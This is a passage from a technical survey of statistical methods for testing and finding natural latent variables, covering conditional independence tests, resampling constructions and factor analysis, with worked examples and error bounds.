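When the observables have several components, Shah and Peters compute T for every pair of components and take the largest absolute value. They compare it with the largest of a set of simulated normal variables that have the same correlations as the products.

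The GCM detects dependence only when it produces a nonzero average covariance. Suppose X1 in the shared-bit example encodes B as whether its first two bits match, instead of as its first bit. Each bit of X1 is then independent of every bit of X2, so the GCM has no power against a constant latent that leaves 0.714 bits unexplained. In simulations from *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025), regression-based tests also did poorly when the residuals were dependent but had zero covariance.

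Testing the residuals for independence instead of covariance can falsely reject mediation, as an example from Shah and Peters shows. Let X1 be Λ times some noise, and X2 be Λ times separate noise. Λ mediates exactly, and the best prediction of either observable is zero. But both residuals tend to be large when Λ is far from zero, so they are dependent and the test will reject.

An analyst can make the GCM more sensitive while keeping it valid by adding transformations of the observables as extra components, such as whether each pair of bits matches, as long as the analyst chooses them without looking at the data. Another option is the weighted GCM, which multiplies each product by a function of Λ so that positive covariance at some values of Λ does not cancel negative covariance at others. He and colleagues describe choosing the weights by training a model to predict the sign of the product.

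The projected covariance measure learns the transformation. In the version of Kook and Lundborg (2024), in *Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data*, X2 is a single number and X1 can be anything, including an image:

1. Split the rows into two halves.
2. On one half, learn to predict X2 from Λ alone and from Λ and X1 together. Let f be the difference between the two predictions, divided by an estimate of the remaining variance.
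3. On the other half, regress X2 on Λ and f on Λ, and compute T from the residuals as in the GCM.
4. Reject only for large positive T, above 1.645 at the 5% level.

In one of Kook and Lundborg's examples, the correlation between the residuals was 0.01 with the GCM and 0.87 with the projected version. The result depends on the random split, so they average T over 5 to 10 splits.

This test detects only changes in the mean of X2, but the mean of a two-valued variable determines its whole distribution. The test is therefore well suited to stochastic redundancy when Λ is a single bit. The analyst replaces X2 with Λ, conditions on Xj, and checks whether the other observables change the predicted probability that Λ = 1.

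### Kernel tests

A kernel is a similarity score between two values, such as exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the lengthscale ℓ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. Using this kernel has the same effect as using an infinite list of transformations of x. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) applied this idea to residuals in a test known as KCI. In its recent form, the test has these steps:

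1. Choose kernels for X1, X2 and Λ.
2. On training rows, fit regressions that predict the transformed X1 and the transformed X2 from Λ.
3. On test rows, take each pair of rows and multiply the similarity of their Λ values, the inner product of their X1 residuals and the inner product of their X2 residuals. Average over all pairs.
4. Give each row a random sign, multiply each pair's product by both signs, and average again. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that exceed the real one.

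With suitable kernels, the population value of the statistic is zero only if X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so the test can detect any dependence with enough data. However, the regression problem is harder. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, note that even in the best case the regression error shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of training rows, so halving it takes 16 times as many rows.

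Regression errors raise the statistic even when Λ mediates. They usually vary smoothly with Λ, so two rows with similar Λ have similar errors in both X1 and X2, and the test counts this similarity as dependence. Pogodin and colleagues' variant, SplitKCI, trains two regressions for X1 on separate halves of the training rows and uses a different one for each row of a pair. Each regression is less accurate, but their errors are less alike, which more than makes up for the lost accuracy.

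In one simulation by Pogodin and colleagues, X1 and X2 had dependent but uncorrelated noise. The GCM had few false rejections but almost never detected the dependence, while KCI and SplitKCI usually did. SplitKCI had fewer false rejections than KCI, although it reached the 5% target only when both regressions had plenty of training data. On real car insurance prices, which they shuffled among drivers of similar risk to remove any dependence, both kernel tests rejected about 5% of the time.

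*MixCIT* (2026) compared several tests on 1,000 to 5,000 rows. KCI detected dependence reliably in every setting, but its running time grew steeply with the number of rows. Fisher-z, a test that assumes linear relationships, rejected a true null hypothesis 55% of the time in one nonlinear setting with 5,000 rows. The paper's own kernel test takes seconds on 10,000 rows.

### Where the false rejections come from

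He et al. attribute most failures of conditional independence tests in practice to regression errors. They prove that a kernel test could be valid at every sample size and still have power if the analyst knew the exact conditional means of the transformed observables given Λ.

Their main experiment has a normally distributed Λ, with X1 = cos(Λ) + 0.1 r1 and X2 = exp(Λ) + 0.1 r2. The noise terms r1 and r2 are independent when Λ mediates. Otherwise their correlation is sin(βΛ), which changes sign as Λ varies. With β = 3, the mediation error is 1 bit, but the GCM cannot detect it because the average covariance is zero.

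KCI can detect this dependence, but only with a good kernel on Λ. If the kernel's lengthscale is too long, positive and negative correlations cancel, as in the GCM. If it is too short, hardly any rows count as similar. Earlier work reused the kernel that predicted X1 or X2 best, but the best lengthscale for prediction can differ greatly from the best one for detecting dependence. With β = 3 and 200 test rows, standard KCI usually missed the dependence. Choosing the lengthscale on the training rows to maximize the approximate power solved this problem.

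Choosing the lengthscale to maximize power can increase false rejections. With 200 training rows, He and colleagues found a range of lengthscales at which the false rejection rate rose sharply. Maximizing power tends to select a lengthscale from that range because shared regression errors look like a strong signal there. With 1,000 training rows, the rate stayed under control at every lengthscale.

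In a second experiment, Λ had three components. He and colleagues used 200 training rows, 200 test rows and 100 runs, and again chose the kernel to maximize power:

| Which components of Λ matter | False rejections | Missed dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same one for X1, X2 and their correlation | 21% | 0% |
| A different one for each | 10% | 8% |

When X1 and X2 depend on the same component, the two regressions tend to make errors in the same places, which produces more false rejections. This situation is likely with a good natural latent, since both observables depend on it strongly.

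Splitting the data does not remove the problem. If the regressions stay fixed while the number of test rows grows, the rejection threshold shrinks towards zero but the false signal does not, so the test eventually rejects almost every time.

He and colleagues also reran an experiment on photographs of faces. They tested whether one region of a face helps to predict a person's age when the rest of the photograph is visible, which amounts to testing the weak redundancy of age across regions of the face. With a network pretrained on other images, the p-values stayed above 5%. When the same network was trained from scratch, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region. An analyst using the less accurate network on the same photographs would have had more reason to reject age as a redundant latent.

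### Redrawing an observable

Regression errors don't matter if the analyst knows the distribution of X1 given Λ. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced the conditional randomization test for this case in *Panning for Gold* (2016):

1. Choose any statistic T that measures dependence between X1 and X2, and compute it on the real rows.
2. In every row, replace X1 with a fresh draw from P(X1|Λ), leaving X2 and Λ unchanged, and recompute T. Repeat this M times to get T(1), ..., T(M).
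3. Compute

p = (1 + number of m with T(m) ≥ T) / (1 + M)

If Λ mediates, the real X1 is one more draw from P(X1|Λ), so the ranking argument for shuffled data applies here too. The test is exact at every sample size, even if T comes from a badly trained neural network, though a poor T reduces the test's power.

*A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes the model-X approach as assuming as much as possible about the distribution of the inputs and as little as possible about how the outcome depends on them. The situation is usually reversed for a candidate latent Λ, because the analyst knows the rule that produces Λ from the observables but not the distribution of the observables.

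The main exception is when the observables come from a simulator. If the simulator draws Λ first and then generates X1 and X2, the analyst can run it again with the same Λ and keep only the new X1. If the rule computes Λ from the observables and Λ has few values, the analyst can generate extra rows until one has the same Λ as the original row. The simulator can also be a language model. In the earlier example of a text's opening, its topic and the model's continuation, the analyst can redraw the continuation by drawing a new opening on the same topic and having the model continue it.

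With real data, the analyst has to estimate P(X1|Λ). Berrett and colleagues prove that the false rejection rate then exceeds α by at most the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the true and estimated distributions of the whole column of X1 values. Errors accumulate over rows, so with 1,000 rows, a KL divergence of only 0.00003 bits per row can raise the false rejection rate by as much as 10 percentage points. Extra rows that record X1 and Λ but not X2 can improve the estimate, but for a model with k parameters, their number must be much larger than k times the number of test rows.

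Berrett and colleagues' conditional permutation test is less sensitive to such errors. It rearranges the existing X1 values among the rows instead of drawing new ones:

1. Pair up the rows at random.
2. For rows a and b with X1 values xa and xb and latent values λa and λb, swap the X1 values with odds of q(xb|λa) q(xa|λb) to q(xa|λa) q(xb|λb), where q is the estimated distribution.
3. Repeat with new pairs, for example 50 times, to get a common starting arrangement.
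4. Produce each of the M copies by running another 50 rounds from that arrangement, and compute the p-value as before.

For example, suppose X1 is a measurement of θ with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. One row has θ = 0 and X1 = 0.1, and another has θ = 1 and X1 = 0.8. The odds of a swap are e^(−2.8), so its probability is about 6%. Two rows with the same θ would swap half the time.

Any factor in q that depends only on X1 or only on Λ cancels in these odds, so the analyst doesn't have to specify it correctly. The worst-case false rejection rate is never higher than that of the randomization test, and Berrett and colleagues report that it was often far lower in their simulations.

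### Knockoffs and weak redundancy

Model-X knockoffs test many variables at once. Geneticists, for example, use them to ask which of thousands of genetic variants affect a disease. With Λ as the outcome, the steps are:

1. Without using Λ, create an artificial copy of each observable, called its knockoff, such that exchanging any observable with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.
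2. Train a model to predict Λ from all the observables and knockoffs. For each observable, subtract the importance of the knockoff from the importance of the original.
3. Select the observables whose difference is at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which (1 + number of differences at or below −t) / (number at or above t) is at most q.

If an observable adds nothing about Λ, its difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of negative differences can be used to estimate how many of the positive ones are due to chance. The false discovery rate, which is the average fraction of selected observables that add nothing about Λ, is at most q.

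The hypothesis for each observable is that Λ is independent of Xj given all the others, which is equivalent to

I(Λ; Xj | all the other observables) = 0

The left-hand side is the weak stochastic redundancy error from leaving out Xj. Weak redundancy therefore holds with zero error if and only if every knockoff hypothesis is true. Someone who proposes a natural latent hopes that knockoffs will select nothing, unlike a geneticist, who uses them to find something. If weak redundancy holds exactly, any selection is a false discovery, so the probability of selecting anything is at most q.

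An empty selection is weak evidence for redundancy, because knockoffs have little power when the observables are near-duplicates. A knockoff of X1 must have the same relationship to X2 as X1 has. If X1 is almost a copy of X2, the knockoff must be too, which makes it almost a copy of X1. For example, the averages of the two groups of 12 measurements have a correlation of 0.980. Any knockoff of the first average must also have a correlation of 0.980 with the second, so its correlation with the original is at least 0.92. The original and the knockoff are then almost equally useful for predicting θ.

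With q = 10%, the threshold in step 3 also requires selecting at least ten observables, so knockoffs can never reject a latent over two or three groups. The conditional randomization test has no such minimum. *Panning for Gold* describes it for a single variable given all the others, so an analyst who can redraw Xj given the other observables can use it to test weak redundancy one observable at a time.

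### Testing while data arrive

All these tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. An analyst who tests after every new batch and stops at the first rejection will falsely reject far more than 5% of the time. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) presents a version of KCI that allows this kind of monitoring.

The test starts with a notional wealth of 1 and bets part of it on each batch. The payoff is high if the new rows show the same pattern of dependence as the earlier ones. If Λ mediates and the payoffs are correctly calibrated, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Rejecting mediation when the wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the false rejection rate at or below 5%, however often the analyst checks.

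Exact calibration requires knowing the conditional means. When they are estimated, each bet can have a small expected profit even if Λ mediates, and these profits compound. If the expected profit is at most 1% of the wealth per batch, the upper limit on the probability of a false rejection rises from 5% to about 14% after 100 batches. He and Sutherland's bound on the profit depends on the product of the two regression errors, as in the GCM.

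He and Sutherland compared their test with three sequential tests that assume a known P(X1|Λ). All four tests controlled false rejections when given the true distribution. When the tests had to learn from the incoming data, two of the three other tests rejected nearly every time on the car insurance data, which was again shuffled to remove dependence. The third usually had fewer false rejections but was slower to detect real dependence.

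One experiment, which is close to a redundancy check, tests whether a full image reveals more about an object's shape than a cropped version does. When the crop contained the whole object, the shape was perfectly redundant, but the competing tests' false rejection rates quickly approached 100%. The kernel test had far fewer false rejections.

### What a test result shows

For the simplest kind of dependence, such as a correlation between two numbers, the power of a 5% test depends on the number of rows multiplied by the error in bits. If the product is 1, the test rejects about 22% of the time, and if it is 10, about 96% of the time. With 100 rows, the test misses an error of 0.01 bits about 78% of the time. With 10,000 rows, it almost always rejects a latent with an error of 0.001 bits, which would be harmless for most purposes. The power is lower if the dependence is spread over many components.

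A failure to reject is informative only if the test had enough power to detect a large error. In real data, the mediation error is almost never exactly zero, so a valid test with enough rows and power against the kind of dependence present will reject nearly every candidate.

### Testing against a tolerance

The alternative is to test whether the error exceeds a stated tolerance ε. To show that a candidate is bad, an analyst has to reject the hypothesis that its error is at most ε. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses a test of this form to check whether a probability is within a chosen distance of one half. To show that a candidate is good, an analyst has to reject the opposite hypothesis, that the error is at least ε. Statisticians usually reserve the name "equivalence test" for this second form.

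The GCM provides a way to show that an error is too large. Shah and Peters prove that if the regressions come from separate rows and are accurate enough, the mean product of the residuals is approximately normal around the true average covariance given Λ, even when Λ does not mediate. This gives a confidence interval for that covariance. If X1 and X2 are numbers between −1 and 1 with an average covariance of c, Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, implies that

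mediation error ≥ c²/2 nats, or 0.72 c² bits

For the constant latent in the shared-bit example, coding the first bits of X1 and X2 as −1 and 1 gives them a covariance of 0.9. A typical sample of 100 rows gives a 95% lower limit of about 0.81 on this covariance. The mediation error is therefore at least 0.48 bits, well above a tolerance of 0.1. When Λ has few values, the regressions are averages for each value of Λ, so this approach needs no smoothness assumption.

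Showing that an error is small requires an assumption about the dependence that covariance misses. Suppose the residuals are jointly normal with the same correlation at every value of Λ. If 1,000 rows give an estimated correlation of 0.02, the 90% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07. A 5% equivalence test checks whether this interval lies within the tolerance. A correlation of 0.07 corresponds to 0.004 bits, so the candidate passes with a tolerance of 0.01 bits. If the assumption is false, a candidate can pass despite a large error. In He and colleagues' example with alternating correlations, the average covariance is zero, so the latent would pass this test with an error of 1 bit.

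If the observables and Λ all have few values, an equivalence test can cover every kind of dependence. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (2026) develops such tests for two variables without a latent, and measures dependence as a distance from independence rather than in bits. An analyst could apply one of these tests separately to the rows for each value of Λ and accept the candidate only if every group passes. This procedure needs no correction for multiple tests, because a bad candidate is accepted only if its worst group passes by mistake.

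The accuracy of these tests depends on the size of the table. At a nominal level of 5%, the simulated rates of wrongly declaring approximate independence ranged from 0 to 13%. For the versions based on a normal approximation, the average rate fell from 5 or 6% for 2×4 tables to almost zero for 5×5 tables. A test with a rate that low usually needs more data to accept a good candidate.

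## Searching recorded variables and resampling them

The estimates and tests so far require a candidate latent. Wentworth and Lorell have proposed two ways to find one. The first is to search for recorded variables that already act as latents for each other, and the second is to build a latent by resampling each observable given the others.

### Three variables that mediate between each other

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. For recorded variables A, B and C, all three of these must be small:

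I(A;B|C), I(A;C|B), I(B;C|A)

With C as the latent, the first is its mediation error over A and B, and the other two are its stochastic redundancy errors. The list is the same whichever variable is the latent, so each variable is a stochastic natural latent over the other two.

One reader's example uses three variables: the temperature of a room, whether the mirror is foggy, and whether a person has goose pimples. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about the person's skin from the mirror. If you know only that the mirror is foggy, you learn nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, provided that fog and goose pimples start at the same temperature. The three variables share the information of whether the temperature is above that point.

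A latent with small errors over three recorded variables can't escape this search. For any latent Λ over A, B and C,

I(A;B|C) ≤ I(A;Λ|C) + I(A;B|C,Λ)

The first term on the right is at most the redundancy error of Λ from C, and the second is at most its mediation error. If I(A;B|C) is 0.5 bits, then the two errors of any latent over the three variables add up to at least 0.5 bits.

The search misses latents that only two variables share. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell described three boxes of doughnuts with the same proportion of big ones. Boxes 1 and 2 also share a proportion of vanilla ones, which differs from box 3's. If the proportions vary from day to day and each observable is a whole box, box 3 gives no information about the flavours in boxes 1 and 2, so those two boxes remain dependent given box 3 and the triple fails. The two proportions together may still be a good natural latent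 for boxes 1 and 2.

### Pruning the search

A dataset with 1,000 variables has about 166 million triples and therefore 499 million conditional mutual informations. At a millisecond each, they would take almost six days to compute. Two facts about pairs make the search much faster.

Variables that are all independent of each other satisfy all three conditions trivially, so only triples with substantial dependence are interesting. The analyst can first compute the mutual information of all 499,500 pairs, which takes about eight minutes at the same speed, and keep the strongly dependent pairs. A triple is worth checking only if all three of its pairs are kept. If each variable depends strongly on 20 others, at most about 63,000 triples remain.

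The second fact is an identity:

I(A;B) − I(A;B|C) = I(A;C) − I(A;C|B) = I(B;C) − I(B;C|A)

If all three conditional terms are between 0 and ε, the three pairwise values differ from each other by at most ε. A triple with pairwise values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 bits therefore fails at a tolerance of 0.1 bits, so the analyst can discard it without computing any conditional term.

Some of the triples that pass will contain variables that are near-copies of one another, such as a temperature in Celsius, in Fahrenheit and rounded to the nearest degree. The trivial baseline from earlier identifies these, because a copy of one variable does as well as any latent. Other triples will pass by chance, so those that remain need to be retested on fresh rows.

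Single measurements are often too noisy for this search, and grouping them helps here too. For three of the 24 measurements of θ, each conditional term is 0.16 bits, which is 22% of the 0.74 bits that any two of them share. For three groups of 8, each term is 0.20 bits, which is 10% of the 2.03 bits that any two groups share. There are far too many possible groups to search, so the analyst has to form them beforehand, for example by instrument or by period.

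### Extracting what the variables share

Lorell's theorem in *Redux* guarantees that a triple with small errors also has a deterministic latent whose total error is larger by at most a constant factor. The proof is not constructive, so the analyst needs a separate method to compute the shared constraint. Lorell lists a constructive proof among the next steps.

In the exact case, this is simple. Wentworth and Lorell start from the two redundancy conditions, which together imply that a value x1 and a value x2 either never occur together or give the same distribution for Λ. This leads to a procedure for any two of the variables:

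1. Draw a point for every value of X1 and every value of X2.
2. Link x1 and x2 if they occur together.
3. Number the connected components, and let Λ be the number of the component that contains the row's values.

Information theorists call this Λ the Gács-Körner common part of X1 and X2. If f1(X1) = f2(X2) always holds, the shared value is constant throughout each component, so Λ determines it. Both redundancy errors of Λ are zero, and its mediation error is I(X1;X2) − H(Λ). If that is also zero, Λ is an exact natural latent. With a triple, the analyst must also check that the third variable determines Λ.

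In the shared-bit example without flips, values of X1 that start with 0 occur only with values of X2 that start with 0, and likewise for 1. The graph therefore has two components, and Λ is B. With 5% flips, the two components merge into one, so Λ is constant and explains none of the dependence between X1 and X2. A single flipped row is enough to join them, and 10,000 rows contain about 500 such rows.

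Sparse data cause the opposite problem. With 20 bits of private noise, each observable has about 2 million possible values, and few of them appear twice in 10,000 rows. Even without flips, the graph breaks up into about 9,950 components, nearly one per row. The procedure then returns a latent that has 13 bits of entropy and appears to have no errors.

### Tolerating noise

The simplest tolerant version keeps a link only if the two values occur together more often than they would under independence. With two noise bits and 10,000 rows, the expected count under independence is 156 rows for each pair of values. Pairs with matching first bits appear about 297 times and the others about 16 times, so this rule recovers B. It fails with six noise bits, where the expected count is only 0.6 rows per pair. The rule then keeps the link for any pair that appears even once, including pairs that appear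 only in flipped rows.

A better version uses the whole table at once. The analyst divides each probability P(x1,x2) by √(P(x1)P(x2)) and computes the singular values of the resulting matrix, which measure the strength of its separate patterns of dependence. The largest is always 1, and the number of singular values equal to 1 is the number of components. In the shared-bit example, the flips lower the second singular value from 1 to 0.9, but the corresponding pattern still separates values that start with 0 from those that start with 1. With six noise bits and 10,000 rows, sampling noise produces singular values only up to about 0.23, so the real pattern is easy to see.

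The analyst can also search for the best way to label the values of X1. If Λ is a function of X1, its three deterministic errors add up to

I(X1;X2) + H(Λ) − 2 I(Λ;X2)

The first term is the total error of a constant latent, so a label has a lower total error than the constant exactly when it shares more than half of its entropy with X2. B has 1 bit of entropy and shares 0.714 bits with X2, so its total is 0.286 bits. An analyst can start with many small groups of values and merge them as long as the total falls. The first term is the same for every label, so it doesn't need to be estimated. The final score should come from rows that weren't used to choose the groups.

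### Resampling every observable at once

The second method developed from an idea that *What is it that makes the concept of "pencil" a good abstraction?* illustrates with genomes. Suppose we throw out a randomly chosen genome, draw a replacement based on all the others, and repeat this many times. If all the genomes start with ATGAA, so will every replacement. If 10% of the others have a particular mutation, the replacement has about a 10% chance of having it. After many repetitions, the only information that survives from the original genomes is what they carried redundantly.

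Repeated resampling is vulnerable to noise in the same way as the components. Suppose an analyst redraws X1 in the shared-bit example given X2, then X2 given the new X1, and so on. Each redraw has a 5% chance of flipping the first bit, so after 20 redraws the bit matches its original value only 56% of the time.

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proposed redrawing every observable only once:

1. For each i, draw X′i from the distribution of Xi given the original values of all the other observables.
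2. Take the whole collection X′ = (X′1, ..., X′n) as the latent.

For example, let X1, X2 and X3 each be 500 rolls of the same biased die. To get X′1, the analyst draws a bias from the posterior given the 1,000 rolls in X2 and X3, then simulates 500 new rolls with that bias. The analyst draws a new bias for X′2 and another for X′3.

If there is a good natural latent, each observable consists of that latent plus private noise. Redrawing an observable replaces its noise but keeps the latent, because the other observables determine the latent. X′ then gives no information about the original data beyond the latent.

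In the shared-bit example, X′1 starts with a noisy copy of C and X′2 with a noisy copy of B. The mediation error of X′ is 0.047 bits, and its stochastic redundancy error is 0.167 bits from each side. The total is 0.380 bits, well below the constant's 0.714, but B and Wyner's hidden bit W both have lower totals.

X′ contains fresh noise, so it satisfies only the stochastic version of redundancy. With ten private noise bits, its deterministic redundancy error is about 20.7 bits from either observable. Someone who wants a latent that two people could share still has to extract the part of X′ that depends on the data.

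### The guarantee

For X′, a small redundancy error implies a small mediation error. The redundancy error from X1 is H(others|X1) − H(others|X1,X′). The other observables have the same joint distribution with X′1 as with X1, so the first term equals H(others|X′1). That is at least H(others|X′), since X′ includes X′1. The redundancy error is therefore at least

H(others|X′) − H(others|X1,X′) = I(X1; others | X′)

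which is the dependence between X1 and the others that X′ leaves unexplained.

Wentworth and Lorell's main result is that X′ can't be much worse than the best latent. If any latent over three or more observables has a mediation error of ε_med and a strong stochastic redundancy error of ε_red, the strong redundancy error of X′ is at most

9 ε_med + 7 ε_red

The proof has four steps. First, if a good latent Λ exists, any one observable nearly mediates between any two others, by the inequality behind the triple search. This remains true when a redrawn observable replaces the original, because the two have the same joint distribution with the rest. Second, leaving out any one observable therefore loses little information about X′. Third, Λ must then contain nearly all the information in the data about X′. Fourth, each observable suffices for Λ, so it also nearly suffices for X′. The 9 and the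 7 come from adding up the errors in these steps. The first step needs a third observable, so the proof doesn't cover the case of two observables.

Wentworth and Lorell checked the construction on the 24 measurements of θ, using exact covariance matrices:

| Error in bits | θ | X′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

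X′ is about as good as the true parameter θ, although its construction doesn't use θ. The guarantee alone would have allowed a strong redundancy error of up to 15 bits.

A large strong redundancy error for X′ rules out any latent with small mediation and redundancy errors. X′ has a strong redundancy error of 2.13 bits, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that every latent over the 24 measurements has 9 ε_med + 7 ε_red of at least 2.13 bits. An exact mediator (ε_med = 0) must therefore have a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits, and no latent has both errors below 0.13 bits.

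The inequality behind the triple search also holds for groups of measurements, which gives a stronger result here without any resampling. If C is one measurement, A is another 11 and B is the remaining 12, then I(A;B|C) is 1.21 bits. The mediation and strong redundancy errors of any latent over the single measurements must therefore add up to at least 1.21 bits.

### Whether a later error affects the guarantee

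The lemma that Gillen and Harwood refuted, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, has a similar name, but it redraws the latent given one observable, whereas the 2024 construction redraws the observables. Wentworth and Lorell soon estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

The mistake was in how the proof approximated KL divergence. It first scaled all the errors down by mixing the latent with a blank value, then used a formula that is accurate when two distributions are nearly equal. But scaling down shrinks both distributions' probabilities without bringing their ratio closer to 1. If one distribution gives a rare value a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.004, shrinking both a thousandfold leaves the ratio at 4. The formula is then about 24% too high no matter how far the scaling goes, and larger ratios make it arbitrarily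 wrong.

The 2024 proof doesn't depend on that lemma or on any approximation of this kind. It uses exact equalities between distributions and rules for adding up KL errors, such as those that Wentworth and Lorell later proved from the chain rule. For three observables, there is also a short way to confirm that a guarantee of this form holds. The redundancy error of X′ from X1 is at most

3 I(X2;X3|X1) + I(X1;X3|X2) + I(X1;X2|X3)

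X′2 and X′3 each contribute I(X2;X3|X1), because each has the same joint distribution with the other two observables as the original it replaces. X′1 contributes the information X2 gives about it beyond what X1 gives, plus the information X3 gives beyond both. The first part is at most I(X2;X3|X1) + I(X1;X2|X3), and the second is at most I(X1;X3|X2). Each of these conditional mutual informations is at most ε_med + ε_red for any latent, so adding the five terms bounds the redundancy error of X′ by 5 (ε_med + ε_red). A triple that passes the search therefore always gives a good X′.

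In October 2025 Lorell proved a replacement for the refuted lemma that uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure error. Under that measure, redrawing the latent preserves mediation and redundancy up to a factor of 5. The result doesn't bound the errors defined here, which use KL divergence.

### Resampling with a learned model

With a real dataset, the analyst doesn't know the distribution of each observable given the others and has to train a model to sample from it. If the observables are patches of an image, the model could fill in a missing patch from its surroundings. The resulting X′ is still a valid latent, since the model is a rule that assigns it a value, and the analyst can measure its errors like those of any other candidate. However, the guarantees assume samples from the exact distribution, which a trained model only approximates.

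A poor model can make the redundancy error look perfect. Suppose it ignores X2 and draws X′1 from the overall distribution of X1, and does the same for X′2. X′ is then pure noise with a redundancy error of zero, while its mediation error in the shared-bit example is the full 0.714 bits. In general, the dependence between Xj and the others that X′ leaves unexplained can exceed the redundancy error from Xj by as much as

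I(Xj; others) − I(X′j; others)

which is the shared information that the model fails to reproduce. The analyst therefore has to measure mediation separately.

A model that has memorized its training rows fails in the opposite way. If it returns the original values, X′ equals X, which mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of 10.286 bits from each observable with ten noise bits. The model should therefore redraw only rows it was not trained on.

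By the chain rule, the KL divergence between exact and learned resampling is the sum, over the observables, of how far each model's expected log loss exceeds H(Xi|others). Wentworth and Lorell prove that a distribution satisfies a condition to within ε if its KL divergence to a distribution that satisfies the condition exactly is at most ε. So if three models are each 0.05 bits worse than ideal and the learned X′ has no redundancy error, the exact X′ has a redundancy error of at most 0.15 bits. If the learned X′ satisfies redundancy only approximately, its error can't simply be added to the 0.15 bits, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

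H(Xi|others) is unknown, so we can't tell how far each model is from the ideal. With samples alone, a bad score doesn't rule out a good latent, because the model may just be poor. X′ also has as many dimensions as the data, so conditioning on it to estimate the mediation error has the problems described earlier for latents with many components. The method is most practical when the data are close to normal, so that covariances are enough, or when the analyst has the generative model.

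### Use on real data

Wentworth originally thought the central use of the theory was calculating natural latents from a distribution. He later called this use somewhat atypical, because he expects most people to find a signal in some other way and then check it. Resampling is mainly useful for ruling out better latents, for example when designing a toy environment that has known natural latents and will be used to train a system.

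Nobody appears to have published measurements of a candidate's mediation and redundancy errors on a real dataset or on a neural network's activations. The published figures come from known distributions. Wentworth and Lorell computed the 0.058 bits for the coin's median from a formula, and the errors in the Gaussian check come from covariance matrices chosen in advance. It is therefore still unknown how small a natural latent's errors typically are in real data, and how often either search would find one.

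## Searching for latent factors that leave the least dependence

Most older search methods guess a rule for Λ and improve it step by step until the observables are as independent as possible given Λ. This is feasible because comparing two candidates is often much easier than measuring either one's mediation error.

### Ranking candidates

The mediation error is H(X1|Λ) + ... + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X|Λ). Replacing each H(Xj|Λ) with H(Xj) − I(Xj;Λ), and H(X|Λ) with H(X) − I(X;Λ), gives

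mediation error = TC(X) + I(X;Λ) − [ I(X1;Λ) + ... + I(Xn;Λ) ]

The total correlation TC(X) is usually the hardest term to estimate, because it contains the joint entropy of all the observables. But it is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, therefore score a latent by the other terms, which measure how much dependence it explains:

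explained dependence = I(X1;Λ) + ... + I(Xn;Λ) − I(X;Λ)

If one candidate explains 3 bits and another explains 2, the first has a mediation error 1 bit lower, whatever TC(X) may be.

When Λ is a function of the data, I(X;Λ) is just H(Λ), and the held-out losses from the redundancy check are enough to bound the score. If a predictor of Λ from Xj has an expected loss of Lj, then I(Xj;Λ) is at least H(Λ) − Lj, so Λ explains at least

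(n − 1) H(Λ) − (L1 + ... + Ln)

For B in the shared-bit example, the best losses are 0 and 0.286 bits, so B explains at least 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits, which is all the dependence. No latent can explain more than the total correlation TC(X), so any latent factor model also gives a lower bound on it. *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation* (2022) uses this bound to measure dependence among brain regions. However, the bound doesn't show how much dependence is left, since a latent that explains 5 bits might leave 0 bits or 500 unexplained.

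For deterministic latents with the same entropy, the ranking covers redundancy as well. The mediation error is TC(X) + H(Λ) minus the sum of the terms I(Xj;Λ), and the redundancy errors add up to n × H(Λ) minus the same sum. Raising the sum by one bit therefore lowers both by one bit. This is Daniel C's corollary, which *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* builds on: at a given entropy, the two errors don't compete. Three latents with 1 bit of entropy in the shared-bit example show the pattern:

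| Candidate latent | I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ) | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 1.714 | 0 | 0.286 |
| A noise bit of X1 | 1 | 0.714 | 1 |
| Whether a noise bit of X1 matches one of X2 | 0 | 1.714 | 2 |

Wyner's hidden bit W shows why the corollary needs deterministic latents. W has 1 bit of entropy and mediates exactly, like B, but its sum is only 1.656 bits. The mediation error is the same because the sum and I(X;W) are both 0.058 bits lower than the corresponding values for B.

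### Factor analysis and latent class models

Psychologists have long used hidden variables to explain dependence. Charles Spearman tried to explain the correlations among school test results with a single factor, general intelligence. In his model, each observable is a multiple of the factor plus its own noise, so the factor mediates by assumption. The 24 measurements of θ follow this model.

Silva and Scheines (2005), in *Generalized Measurement Models*, describe the usual procedure for factor analysis. The analyst chooses a number of factors, fits the model assuming that all variables are normally distributed, and then rotates the factors, replacing them with combinations of one another that are easier to interpret. Silva and Scheines object that the rotation has no formal justification. The objection matters less if Λ is the whole set of factors, because a rotation can be undone and therefore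 leaves the mediation error and the stochastic redundancy errors unchanged.

A single-factor model also makes a prediction that an analyst can check without finding the factor. For any four observables, these three products of covariances must be equal:

cov(X1,X2) cov(X3,X4) = cov(X1,X3) cov(X2,X4) = cov(X1,X4) cov(X2,X3)

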